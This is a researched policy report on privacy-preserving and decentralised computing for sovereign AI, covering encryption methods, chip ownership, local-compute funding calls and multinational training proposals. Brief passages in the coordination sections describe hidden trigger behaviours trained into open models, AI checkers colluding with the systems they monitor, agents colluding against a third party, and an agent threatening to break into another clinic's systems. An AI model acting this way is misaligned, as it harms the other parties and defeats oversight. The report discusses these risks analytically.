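# Privacy-preserving and decentralised computing for sovereign AI

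## Sovereign AI and the methods for computing on private data

Sovereign AI is AI that a country, an institution or a person can use and shape without another party being able to read the data, dictate the terms or withdraw access. Hardly anyone has it in full. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from two policy institutes in Washington and Brussels, treats it as a spectrum of strategies that give a country more freedom to decide for itself, because almost no country could supply every layer alone, from minerals and chips to models. Two lines of research could move users along that spectrum. One develops methods for computing on data without exposing it to whoever runs the computer. The other develops decentralised computing, in which many owners pool their machines so that no single company can cut off everyone's access.

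A health ministry may want to use a strong language model on patient files, for example to summarise a record before an appointment or to extract diagnoses from twenty years of typed letters. The ministry has the files, but it does not own the model, which a foreign company built, or enough chips to run one of that size. Ministries in this position usually send the files to a cloud provider that hosts the model and rely on the promises in the contract.

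Real institutions are in a similar position. Muslim, Mohd Asri and Lyons (2026), in *Sovereign Language Models for Regional Health Research*, point out that regional health services hold most of Europe's long-run clinical data, much of it free text that few people have analysed, while published work on language models in clinical research comes mostly from rich academic hospitals using commercial clouds. Ireland is still moving from fragmented paper files to digital ones, and an opinion piece in The Irish Times, *We need to know who will control our health data* (2026), has already raised the question of control. In Saudi Arabia, the technology chief of a Riyadh public health cluster, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Where MENA CIOs draw the line on AI sovereignty*, runs scheduling and supply-chain software on global clouds but keeps anything trained on identifiable clinical data on sovereign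 infrastructure, whereas the ministry in the example wants to send patient files out.

### Who has to trust whom

The ministry's problem involves three parties: the data owner, the model owner and the service provider that operates the computers. The terms are from *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs, a security firm, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

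The ministry, as data owner, fears that staff at either of the other two organisations will read the files, copy them or train a later model on them. It may also fear that a foreign court will order access to them. Tanner and colleagues list foreign legal access, and laws that compel a provider to cooperate with its own government, among the reasons states want AI under their own control.

Model owners need protection too. A model's value lies in its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without permission or payment. *SpliTEE* (2026), a paper on private use of language models, identifies this as the obstacle to giving customers the best models. Theft is also a security risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND that strongly recommends sealed hardware for the weights of models with dangerous capabilities,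 whose likely thieves include the most capable states.

The operator holds the strongest position of the three. It supplies the machine and the underlying software, and without special protection it can read anything in the machine's memory, according to *Security Model*, documentation from the Canadian model developer Cohere. An operator with this access has to answer for every leak, so it often prefers to host the service while proving that it cannot see inside. However, *Primary Roles*, a guide from the chip maker NVIDIA, also assigns the operator storage, monitoring and incident response, all of which are easier when it can see inside. The data owner, meanwhile, wants to decide which operational data anyone may log or keep.

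One party can hold more than one role. If the ministry bought the chips and ran the foreign company's model on its own premises, it would also become the operator. This would leave the ministry with less to fear but give the model owner more cause for concern.

Users can also lose access to models under outside control because of commercial or political decisions made elsewhere, as Muslim and colleagues warn. Methods for hiding data can't prevent this, so a ministry could keep its files secret and still lose the model overnight.

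### Why ordinary encryption stops short

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes training as a repeated process in which chips take a batch of text, change the weights slightly so that the model fits that text better, and pass the change on to the other chips. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, in about 235,000 rounds of updating. Developers and regulators measure the total work of training in FLOP, or arithmetic operations.

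DeepSeek v3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download its weights and run it. The ministry could do so now if it had the hardware. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 1.3 terabytes, more than any single AI chip holds, so running even one copy requires a cluster of chips.

Inference means running a finished model without changing its weights. The machine multiplies the user's tokens through the weights to produce one new token, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Each request about a patient exposes that patient's file and the answer. Training on patient files exposes the whole archive, and the finished weights may retain pieces of it that anyone with access to the model can try to extract.

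Governments already encrypt their files. Lowyat.NET's *Gobind* reports that Malaysia's digital minister told parliament in 2026 that government data must be encrypted in storage and in transit with keys the government owns, so that a foreign provider cannot open the data even if foreign authorities ask for it. This does not protect the data while a model runs on it. The machine has to do arithmetic on the file's contents, and an ordinary cipher destroys the relations between numbers that arithmetic depends on. If the ministry's key turns 7 into 4,193, for example, multiplying 4,193 by three does not give the encrypted form of 21. The machine therefore has to decrypt the file first. During the calculation, the file and the model's weights are unencrypted in memory, and whoever controls the memory can copy both.

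Malaysia's other rules address that gap without new technology. Confidential and restricted data may go only into domestic private or hybrid clouds. AI contracts forbid suppliers from training on government data and require them to delete it after processing. Agencies must minimise, conceal or anonymise data before an AI system processes it. The drawback is that models running abroad cannot be used on the most sensitive data.

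### The methods and what each one asks the user to trust

Regulators call the technical methods for protecting private data privacy-enhancing technologies. DSIT's *Cost-benefit awareness tool* (2024), a UK government guide, distinguishes traditional ones, such as encryption of stored and transmitted data, from a newer group. Five methods matter most for AI.

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a processor that keeps data and programs sealed from the machine's operator. The processor decrypts the data only inside the enclave. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave is running, which a ministry can check remotely before it sends anything.

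Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data it cannot read and return an encrypted result. The ministry would keep the key, so the operator would see only ciphertext and only the ministry could decrypt the result.

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result while each holds only meaningless fragments of the others' data. For example, ten hospitals could find their total number of cases of a rare disease without any of them disclosing its own count.

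Federated learning trains a shared model while the data stay with their owners. In a group of hospitals, for example, a coordinator sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own files and returns only the changes to the weights. The coordinator then combines these changes into a new version for the next round. DSIT gives the example of a voice recogniser that improves on users' phones without the recordings leaving the phones.

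Differential privacy adds random noise that puts a provable limit on what a result reveals about any one record. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, as ITIF's *What Are Privacy Enhancing Technologies?* (2025) notes. It suits published statistics and trained models better than bedside use: a hospital cannot blur the record of the patient it is about to treat, a limit that the UK's data protection regulator spells out in ICO's *How can PETs help with data protection compliance?*

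The same regulator distinguishes input privacy, where the party processing the data cannot see it, from output privacy, where the result does not reveal information about the people in the data. Enclaves, homomorphic encryption and MPC provide input privacy, but the result of a computation that uses them can still include a patient's name. Differential privacy protects the output, but not the raw records before the noise is added.

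| Method | What it hides, and from whom | What the user must trust instead | Training or inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Inputs and outputs, and the weights if their owner wishes, from the operator of the machine | The chip maker, the secrecy of its signing keys, the physical safety of the machine and the program inside | Both |
| Homomorphic encryption | Inputs and outputs from whoever runs the calculation | The mathematics of the cipher and whoever holds the secret key | Mainly inference; in training, mostly for combining encrypted updates |
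| Secure multi-party computation | Each party's data from the other parties | That the parties do not pool their fragments | Both |
| Federated learning | Raw records from the coordinator and the other participants, but not the updates | That nobody reconstructs records from the updates or the finished model | Training |
| Differential privacy | Any single person's record from those who see the result or use the model | Whoever adds the noise, and the choice of how much | Training and published statistics |

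The OECD's *Emerging Privacy Enhancing Technologies* groups enclaves with homomorphic encryption and MPC as tools for processing encrypted data. This is slightly misleading for a buyer, because the processor in an enclave works on unencrypted data and relies on the chip's design to keep the operator out, whereas in the other two methods the machine never holds unencrypted data. Homomorphic encryption can also protect less when more than one party contributes data. If two ministries encrypt their files under one key, the holder of that key may be able to read both sets, and the ICO warns that the method does not guarantee protection in that case.

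Each method leaves some gap in protection, so engineers combine them. DSIT's guide describes a network in which hospitals train locally inside enclaves and encrypt their updates on the way to the coordinator, which adds noise before anyone sees the combined model. Each layer stops one more party from reading some of the data, but adds work. The cryptographic layers remain the hardest to use for running large language models. According to *SpliTEE*, they need heavy computation or communication, require changes to the model, and leave part of the calculation unencrypted.

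### Distributed, decentralised and federated training

Terminology becomes a problem once training spreads over several places. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, complain that policy debate often conflates "distributed" and "decentralised". Specialists do this too. Epoch AI's essay uses "decentralized" both for Microsoft or Google linking their own giant data centres and for thousands of strangers pooling spare machines over the internet.

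In distributed training, one developer trains a model across several of its own sites, so no one else gains a say in the model. Developers do this mostly to get enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, and they cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which few places can deliver to a single site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5.

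In decentralised training, many independent owners train one model together, usually over the internet. The startup Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion weights, using chips on different continents. The method distributes ownership of the machines but does not hide data, because in the common technique each participating site holds a copy of the model and receives a share of the training text. A ministry that trained on patient files this way would be sending them to strangers. Control is also less distributed than the name suggests. Kryś and colleagues use "decentralised" only for training without any central coordinating body, and they acknowledge that no protocol had fully achieved this when they wrote.

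In federated learning, the data stay where they are. Whether this counts as decentralised depends on which part of the system is being described. *Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) observes that in the standard version every participant depends on one central server. This forms a star network, which the engineer Paul Baran classed as centralised in a typology the field still uses. Machine-learning researchers nevertheless call federated learning decentralised because the data are spread out, and then divide it further into "centralised" and "decentralised" types. The paper proposes that anyone using the word should state what it refers to, such as ownership or authority. Under this proposal, a consortium in which eight hospitals keep their own files while one company runs the server would be described as decentralised in its data and centralised in its authority.

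A rule against "decentralised training" that doesn't define the term could cover those eight hospitals, whose model may be tiny, and miss a company that splits an enormous training run between its own sites. Similarly, a ministry that buys a "decentralised" system to gain independence could find that a single foreign firm runs the coordinator.

### Where the research agenda comes from

The methods come from privacy engineering, and much of the work predates large language models. In *On collaborative artificial intelligence and cybersecurity operations between allies*, Bogdanov, chief scientist of the Estonian company Cybernetica, traces the funding to American agencies, including the defence research agency DARPA, and to successive European Commission research programmes. In 2022 and 2023 the British and American governments ran joint prize challenges on federated learning with added protections.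 Official support has remained measured. The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies*, from 2025, recommends that governments encourage adoption but adds that the methods are "not silver bullets", since balancing usefulness, efficiency and ease of use remains difficult even when the methods are combined.

States supplied the political demand. Tanner and colleagues trace it from China's policy of "cyber sovereignty", set out in a 2010 white paper, through Europe's broader idea of digital sovereignty and its data protection law, to other countries' rules that data gathered on their territory must stay there. With AI, states extended their claim to sovereignty from data to chips, computing and models. Export controls on technology then showed governments what losing access would mean.

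Funders and research institutes have since combined privacy-preserving and decentralised computing. The Foresight Institute, a San Francisco non-profit that supports emerging technology, included both "Private AI" and "Decentralized & Cooperative AI" in a 2025 funding call. Under the first heading, it offered money for confidential computing and infrastructure that distributes trust. The second covered AI systems that cooperate and negotiate with one another, a broader idea than pooling machines. Its 2026 call gave priority to hardware, with grants for computers that it wants individuals or communities to physically own. *Privacy and Security Foundations for training scalable decentralized AI* (Aaraj, Mateu and Sucasas, 2025), from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, proposes combining federated learning with MPC and homomorphic encryption so that developers can train on data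 that security and compliance rules now keep out of reach.

People who draw on this work disagree about its purpose. The Foresight Institute funds work based on the view that people and communities should run AI on their own machines, because those who rent computing can lose access to it. Others, including Bogdanov, think allied countries should build AI together while each keeps control of its own data. Supporters of compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it needs, want large-scale computing to stay where regulators can see it. They worry that regulators could not see training spread over thousands of private machines.

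## The case for AI that people and communities run themselves

The Foresight Institute made the fullest recent case for spreading control over AI in two calls for grant proposals in 2026. *I. Local Compute* is about hardware, and *II. Coordination and accountability* is about how people and AI systems could keep one another in check. On hardware, Foresight argues that AI is becoming indispensable for thinking and working, so people increasingly need access to computing to pursue their own goals. Five companies own most of the computing, and anyone who rents it can lose their privacy or their access. Open-weight models are now good enough to use instead of closed ones, but most people lack the machines to run them, and Foresight wants people to own those machines.

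Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, makes the same case from democratic theory in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He argues that democracy and open science both rest on distrust of concentrated power, and that the incentives of a few organisations are moving AI towards concentration without anyone having planned it. A new version of a leading model now costs billions of dollars to train, and the universities behind many of the original breakthroughs can hardly get computing on that scale. Foresight adds that independent researchers need their own machines to test AI systems for dangers and to study questions that no company has a commercial reason to pursue.

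Agency doesn't obviously require ownership, though. Few people feel less free because they don't own a power station. Foresight's case depends on two ways AI providers differ from electricity companies. AI providers can often see what their customers send, whereas an electricity company can't read its customers' letters. Most AI providers also lack the legal duty to supply customers that electricity companies usually have.

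### Who owns the chips

Foresight puts the five companies' share of the world's AI computing at 71%. That matches Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch added up chips from several makers and converted them into equivalents of NVIDIA's H100 chip by comparing how many simple operations each can do per second. It acknowledges that the count misses some owners and that real performance varies with the task. An Epoch AI newsletter puts the same five companies' share at "about two-thirds". Roughly 70% is therefore a fair reading, but the estimates are too imprecise to support an exact percentage.

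Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the underlying dataset, covers chip ownership, not use, so the 71% is not the share that frontier AI labs use. Much of the computing that Google and Meta own goes to recommendation feeds and, in Google's case, to outside customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers had access to less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

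Ownership is still the right thing to count for Foresight's argument, which is about the companies that rent out computing. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from these five providers. The five compete, so a customer who dislikes one provider's prices can move to another. Moving would help much less against a US government order, since all five are American.

### What a landlord can do

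Foresight lists three risks of renting computing: data may be exposed, prices may rise steeply, and users may lose access if cloud companies or a government decide the computing would be better used elsewhere. It cites a 2026 case in which researchers lost access to models overnight, with little explanation, after the US government intervened over Anthropic's Mythos. How far owning hardware protects a whole country from losing access is a separate question.

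Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has argued for years that people should favour technologies that help defenders and keep power decentralised. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin (2026) worries most that people will give up the privacy they gained from encrypted messaging by feeding their whole lives to AI models in the cloud.

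Current evidence suggests that renting AI is cheaper than running it at home. The newsletter *Conversations-32* compares a $2,400-a-year subscription to Anthropic's Claude with about $250,000 of hardware for a comparable home setup. Spread over five years, the hardware costs around $50,000 a year, roughly 20 times the subscription, before electricity and maintenance, and the model is still worse. A home machine also sits idle while its owner is asleep or at work, when a chip in a data centre could be serving other customers.

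Foresight recognises that cost is a problem and asks applicants to show how the hardware could pay for itself, for instance by selling idle capacity on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. It also urges people to act soon because it expects prices to be higher next year. But someone who sells idle capacity on a home machine becomes an operator, and may be able to read the questions that strangers send to it.

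### What people can already run

Foresight says that open models have improved enough in the last eighteen months that researchers no longer need closed ones. Buterin's post is a useful test of that claim because he wants it to be true but reports where it fails. He ran a 35-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on three machines that a well-off individual could buy. A laptop with a high-end NVIDIA graphics chip produced 90 tokens per second, NVIDIA's small desktop AI computer produced 60, and a laptop with an AMD chip produced 51. Buterin finds anything below 50 too slow to be worth using.

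A version with 122 billion weights slowed to about 20 tokens per second on two of the machines and would not run on the fastest, probably for lack of memory. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, the model takes up about 61 gigabytes, and the fastest laptop's graphics chip has 24. DeepSeek v3, which is more than five times as large, is far too big for any of the three.

Buterin thinks that AI on a laptop can already do limited tasks such as transcription, summaries and translation well. In his programming tests, the smaller Qwen model wrote a working Snake game on the first attempt, but it could not write a specialised piece of cryptographic code, even after repeated corrections. Claude wrote that code on its first attempt. He concludes that local AI is "far from powerful enough" for much of the work he cares about, including most serious programming. He would have a local model manage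 the work and send questions to a stronger remote model when necessary, after removing private details. For people who can't afford such a laptop, he suggests that friends buy one machine together and connect to it remotely.

So Foresight's claim holds for routine work on one person's computer, and for more demanding work where a group can pay for a cluster. People who own the machine still have to trust the company that trained the model. James Landay, who directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), points out that open weights let people run a model privately but don't show them what it learned from or why it behaves as it does. Buterin lists the possibility that a developer has deliberately trained in a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.

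### Many systems checking one another

People who owned their hardware would have their own AI systems, and those systems would have to deal with one another. Alignment is the work of getting AI to do what people intend. At present, a single company usually does most of this work for a given model. It chooses the values, trains the model, tests it and watches for misbehaviour. If the company makes a mistake, or someone takes control of it, every user of the model is affected.

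Foresight wants research on decentralised alignment, in which many systems and people check one another and no single authority controls the checks. It asks for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that monitor each other, and for proofs of good behaviour that others can verify. If a health ministry's agent ordered medicines, for example, a model from a different developer could compare every order with stock levels, an official could approve the large ones, and several hospitals could each keep a copy of the log. Anyone trying to corrupt the ordering would have to get past all of them.

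This only works if the checkers fail in different ways. If two models each miss one bad order in 20, and their mistakes are independent, only one bad order in 400 gets past both. If they were trained on the same data and tend to miss the same orders, close to one in 20 still gets through. Buterin relies on the same reasoning when he pairs a language model with a human. His agent can read his messages and send him notes, but it needs his approval to message anyone else. He hopes that people and models make different mistakes, but he doesn't measure how often they do.

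Foresight thinks human control is worth keeping only where it demonstrably improves results, where responsibility or legitimacy requires it, or where giving it up would be irreversible. In other cases it warns of "oversight theatre", in which a person signs off but nobody is really in charge. It also wants insurers to assess AI companies, so that some judgement comes from outside both the companies and the state, though it admits that the worst accidents could cost more than any insurer could pay.

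The Institute for Decentralized AI is also working on this idea. Its *Call for Funded Academic Visitors at Oxford and Stanford* defines decentralized AI as AI whose computing, data, governance and control many parties share, with "no single switch or owner". The institute is spending most of its first year on the security of such systems. It says its work is mostly not about blockchains, though many people assume that is what "decentralized AI" means. Foresight took some of the topics in its own call from the institute's map of open research problems.

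In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, a paper from the MIT Media Lab, Singh, Lu and colleagues go further than Foresight on the role of coordinators. They object to ordinary federated learning because the central server decides who takes part, so everyone's interests have to fit those of whoever runs it. They take the internet as their example, where anyone can put up a website by following shared standards. They admit that removing the central server makes abuse harder to police, since anonymous participants can submit poisoned updates or benefit without contributing.

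According to Envisioning's *Decentralized Alignment* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab uses the term differently, to mean letting many users and organisations retrain models to suit their own values. This spreads out the choice of values but need not involve any mutual checking.

### Boundaries as something to agree on

Agents without a common authority need rules they can all find and accept. Foresight prefers to start from an idea by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) uses "boundary" to mean a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell's membrane, the fence around a family's yard, an office network's firewall or a state's border.

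Boundaries matter because of how bargaining works. In the mathematician John Nash's theory, a deal depends on what each side would get if the talks failed. If these fallbacks are d₁ and d₂, and the two sides would get u₁ and u₂ from a deal, Nash's solution is the deal that maximises (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Suppose two clinics send AI agents to divide the €100,000 they would save by buying equipment together. Buying alone, the first clinic would save €20,000 and the second €40,000. Nash's bargaining formula gives the first clinic €40,000 and the second €60,000, so each gets €20,000 more than it would save alone. Now suppose the first clinic's agent can break into the second's purchasing system and threatens to wreck its separate deal. Even if the agent never acts on the threat, the formula now treats the second clinic as saving nothing alone, and gives the first clinic €60,000 and the second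 €40,000.

If both agents treat each other's systems as off limits, what each would get without a deal stays the same, and they bargain only over the joint gain from cooperating. Critch's everyday example is two people who disagree and go home. Each can walk away because other people generally leave them alone at home.

The agents still have to settle on the same rule. Critch draws on Schelling points, which are answers that people converge on because each expects the others to choose them. In his later essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, two people must meet in Paris without contacting each other, and he expects both to go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. A firewall is similarly obvious to both sides. An agent can respect it without knowing what the other clinic wants, whereas combining everyone's preferences would require the clinics to reveal them and somebody to weigh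 them. Critch suggests that AI agents could converge in this way when their users can't share all their data.

Critch presents the bargaining proposal as a research idea, and Foresight is asking applicants to formalise and test it. The proposal's weak point is enforcement. A boundary protects a fallback if it is physically strong, if a social convention defends it, or if the parties would have agreed to it before knowing who would be stronger. An agent far more powerful than its neighbours could ignore all three. Boundaries therefore work best among agents of roughly equal power, which gives the proposal's supporters another reason to want computing spread widely.

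### Nodes, grants and deliverables

The Foresight Institute runs hubs, which it calls nodes, in San Francisco and Berlin, and is adding one in Cape Town with the Cape Institute for Safe AI. The programme, described in *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, offers researchers funding, office space and time on private computing clusters. Grants typically run from $30,000 to $100,000. Foresight strongly prefers people who will work at a node in person, and grantees must publish their code, data and results. In the long run, Foresight wants independent nodes in many regions that share computing and talent but govern themselves.

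The local computing call is for a prototype cluster that an ordinary person could set up at home, software that runs it without expert help, and a business plan for selling such clusters in places with different electricity and internet connections. The coordination call is for tools that help groups make decisions, ways for agents to monitor one another, and open protocols built on boundaries.

Applications closed on 31 October 2026 and Foresight expects the review to take about three months, so this round has no results yet. The largest typical grant would pay for less than half of the home setup that *Conversations-32* prices at $250,000. Foresight is funding designs that others could copy, but whether lay people do so depends on costs that a grant can't change.

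### What its supporters concede

Foresight has long supported openness, and its co-founder Christine Peterson coined the term "open source software" in 1998. It accepts, though, that open models and open computing "can be dangerous in some ways". Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and whoever runs it can try to remove its safeguards. Foresight argues that centralisation carries risks too, and that outside researchers need access to find dangers. The comparison is fair, but Foresight doesn't say which risk is larger, and the answer may change as models get stronger. Home clusters like those Foresight describes would mostly run existing models. Regulators worry more about people pooling many machines to train new ones.

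Foresight also concedes that whatever makes cooperation easier makes collusion and manipulation easier, but argues that the structures through which agents cooperate are the natural place to build in safeguards. For example, two agents that negotiate well on behalf of their clinics could also agree to overcharge a third. Safeguards of this kind are plausible for agents that use a shared protocol with a log that others can inspect. They do little about agents that communicate outside the protocol, or about checkers that collude with the systems they are supposed to check.

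Singh and colleagues add two further problems. When something goes wrong in a system that nobody runs, it is hard to say who was at fault. They hope for cryptographic records that show where a contribution came from without exposing the contributor. Decentralised systems also tend to centralise again. Cryptocurrency was supposed to remove middlemen, but a few exchanges became enormously powerful. The paper recommends open standards that let newcomers challenge whoever dominates. ForkLog reports that Buterin wants governments to help prevent such dominance through common technical standards, like the European Union's rule on USB-C chargers, and an end to contracts that stop employees from joining competitors. Foresight's suggestion that people sell spare computing through OpenRouter could also lead to centralisation if most home clusters came to depend on one marketplace for their income.

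## The case for countries building AI together without pooling their data

People can run existing open-weight models on their own machines, but training a new leading model costs more than most countries can pay. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes that middle-sized countries share that cost and then each run the finished model domestically. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, published the memo, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is a co-author. The proposal is for what the memo calls "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers, useful data and some computing, but too little to keep up alone with the most capable models.

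The memo starts from the premise that a country relying on American or Chinese AI runs the same risks as anyone who rents computing, but one that holds back to avoid those risks may fall behind in productivity, science and military strength.

The memo argues that countries can't count on a continued supply of open-weight models, because security agencies will probably press developers to stop releasing weights once open models become dangerous enough. A government could keep any model it had already downloaded, but it would get no successor. How much that matters depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones, and estimates vary widely. Abecassis and colleagues give three months for some abilities and more than six months overall, while Tanner and colleagues cite an average of 15 months.

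### Who has the computing

In their memo, Abecassis and colleagues put the United States at about 75% of the world's AI computing, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. The US and Chinese figures come from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of known computing clusters. The EU figure is less certain. The memo's own chart, from October 2025, shows the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7, which includes Japan and Canada but leaves out most of the EU.

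The chart also covers only a small part of the world's chips. Its three groups total about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates 17.1 million worldwide. Analysts at the Federal Reserve (2026), who use the same kind of cluster data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China discloses so little.

Newer estimates use other methods and show much the same imbalance, though China's share is less certain than the American lead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from customs records, published in October 2026, that 72% of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts by owner and gives Chinese companies a lower share, just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled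 chips, which Epoch AI elsewhere puts at roughly a third of China's total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes Europe's share will still be around 5% in 2031.

Europe's plans are large by its own standards. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 AI chips, is already running. France expected its Alice Recoque machine in 2026, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues value the EU's commitments at over €20 billion and project that one leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028. Europe's commitments would therefore buy about one such cluster, and the plan spreads the chips over five sites. They accept that keeping up would probably take much more money.

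Nearly all these chips would be American. The memo assumes the United States will keep selling them and says that ending this dependence would need a separate investment in chipmaking.

The memo found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar either work outside the United States and China or come from a third country. It expresses hope that a well-funded project with an ethical purpose could "call home" many of them. The figure makes that hope look more realistic than it is, because it counts people with ties elsewhere, such as a French researcher who has spent 20 years in California, whether or not they would move. The memo is right that money for chips isn't enough, though. It cites Meta, which had plenty of computing and data but still struggled to reach the frontier, and attributes this partly to a shortage of leading researchers.

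### Why share training and not use

In *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary on the OECD's AI policy site, the same group compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. The cost of writing is fixed, but printing costs rise with the number of readers.

If n countries equally share a training cost of F, each pays F/n. Each also pays its own running costs, which are roughly the cost of an answer, c, times the number of answers its people want, q, so its total bill is F/n + c × q. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026. At that price, ten countries training separately would spend $11 billion on ten similar models, whereas training one together would cost them $110 million each. Sharing the model does not reduce running costs, because a hospital in Lisbon uses the same chip time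 to summarise a record whether or not a hospital in Oslo uses the same model.

Countries could also save some money by pooling inference, because a shared data centre leaves fewer chips idle. But they would give up control over sensitive files, and the saving is small next to the cost of training.

The $1.1 billion may also be too low. It starts from the estimated cost of one 2025 model, Grok 4, and assumes costs grow 2.4-fold each year. According to the memo, the chief executive of Anthropic expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026. Leading developers also pay for failed experiments and several large runs a year. These are fixed costs too, so higher spending strengthens the argument for sharing but makes the project harder to fund.

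Members can run the model at home only if each of them holds the weights, and the memo leaves open whether they will. The founders could license the model to members, run it from a central service or release it to everyone. Under a central service, the health ministry would again be sending patient files abroad, and it would depend on its partners instead of an American company. If every member held the weights, no partner could withdraw them, but they could be stolen from many more places.

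Under the memo's proposal, countries would still pool some data. Most training text is already public. Members would share the cost of cleaning data and paying experts to label it, and would even combine some proprietary datasets. For sensitive data, the memo suggests federated learning.

### What has run and what governments have only announced

As one example of federated learning between national computing centres, Abecassis and colleagues cite the partnership between GENCI, France's national supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol, which runs Isambard-AI, one of Britain's most powerful AI computers. They write that this work shows countries can already pool computing without centralising sensitive data.

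Going by the published announcements, the UK-France partnership still only intends to train models jointly. In July 2025, the University of Bristol's *UK-France Summit* announcement committed the two partners to assessing federated and distributed learning, and to running joint training courses, exchanges and seminars. The British government added £894,000 in May 2026. Its press release, *Millions to benefit from Sci Tech deal between UK and France*, describes this as giving researchers on both sides access to computing, and doesn't mention federated training. In November 2026, *Placing the Control Plane* (2026), a paper on federated learning across supercomputers, credited two machines in Bristol and one in Cambridge, but none in France.

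The OECD.AI summary also cites the Trillion Parameter Consortium, in which supercomputing centres and laboratories from many countries work on very large models for science and engineering. American institutions belong to it, so it does little to reduce other members' dependence on American technology. The summary describes a shared mission and expertise, but names no model that the members have trained together.

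Other groups have done real training across sites, and the most advanced effort is inside one country. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how three American nuclear-weapons laboratories, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, trained models together while each kept its raw data on site. They began by continuing the training of Meta's open Llama models, with up to 70 billion weights, on scientific papers split evenly among the three. They have since moved the system to classified machines and used it on proprietary data. This is good evidence that institutions with secrets can train models together. But all three laboratories answer to the same government, and none had to negotiate with a foreign state over who would own the result.

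Models trained across borders are much smaller. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a model of 0.6 billion weights that researchers trained across LUMI in Finland, Frontier in the United States and Snellius in the Netherlands. DeepSeek v3 has over a thousand times as many weights. Each site trained on a different part of the text. None of the three could start a job on demand, because public supercomputers serve many scientists through separate queues. A consortium that wanted to train quickly would need its own machines, or at least priority on shared ones.

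A more ambitious project planned to train a 32-billion-weight model across several European machines. EuroHPC JU's *Joint Proof of Concept* reports that EuroHPC JU, which funds Europe's shared supercomputers, gave the team 800,000 node-hours on LUMI for three months from November 2025, but it doesn't show that the training worked. A group at the University of Turin had already tried the approach with a Llama-type model. HPC4AI's *HPC Federation* describes that as, to the group's knowledge, the first such attempt across distant supercomputers.

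Switzerland trained Apertus, a multilingual model with 70 billion weights, without partner countries. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built it on a single supercomputer, with engineers from NVIDIA and HPE. A mid-sized country can therefore produce a useful model alone, but it needs partners to match the frontier, and no multinational project has yet come close to that scale.

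### Managing dependence instead

Tanner and colleagues doubt that countries should aim for the frontier unless they have the resources. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government works out where it depends on others, reduces the dependencies it can and spreads the rest among several suppliers. For each layer of AI, from minerals to applications, it would ask whether a disruption there would hold up everything else, and whether policy could improve matters within three to five years. It would also ask whether there are real alternatives to the current supplier and, if not, whether contracts or technical design could limit the damage.

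By these tests, advanced chips matter enormously, but most countries can do little about them soon. They can do more about applications. For example, a health service can adapt an existing model to its own language and laws, and write contracts that let it change supplier. Tanner and colleagues think applications are where most countries can realistically gain sovereignty, and they warn that national projects can end up duplicated or abandoned. Their two institutes receive donations from several of the American companies that would lose business if countries built their own models. They say the donations don't influence their findings, and their argument about chips holds regardless of the funding.

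In *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Organization, Belli and Bhinder come closer to the multinational plan. They think few countries should want to supply every layer themselves, and they care more about countries keeping the ability to choose. They favour shared regional clouds and federated computing as more realistic for countries that depend heavily on foreign technology. They also recommend common technical standards, even between partners who don't fully trust each other, because standards make it easier to leave. Open models alone won't secure the ability to choose if control of the computing they run on stays concentrated.

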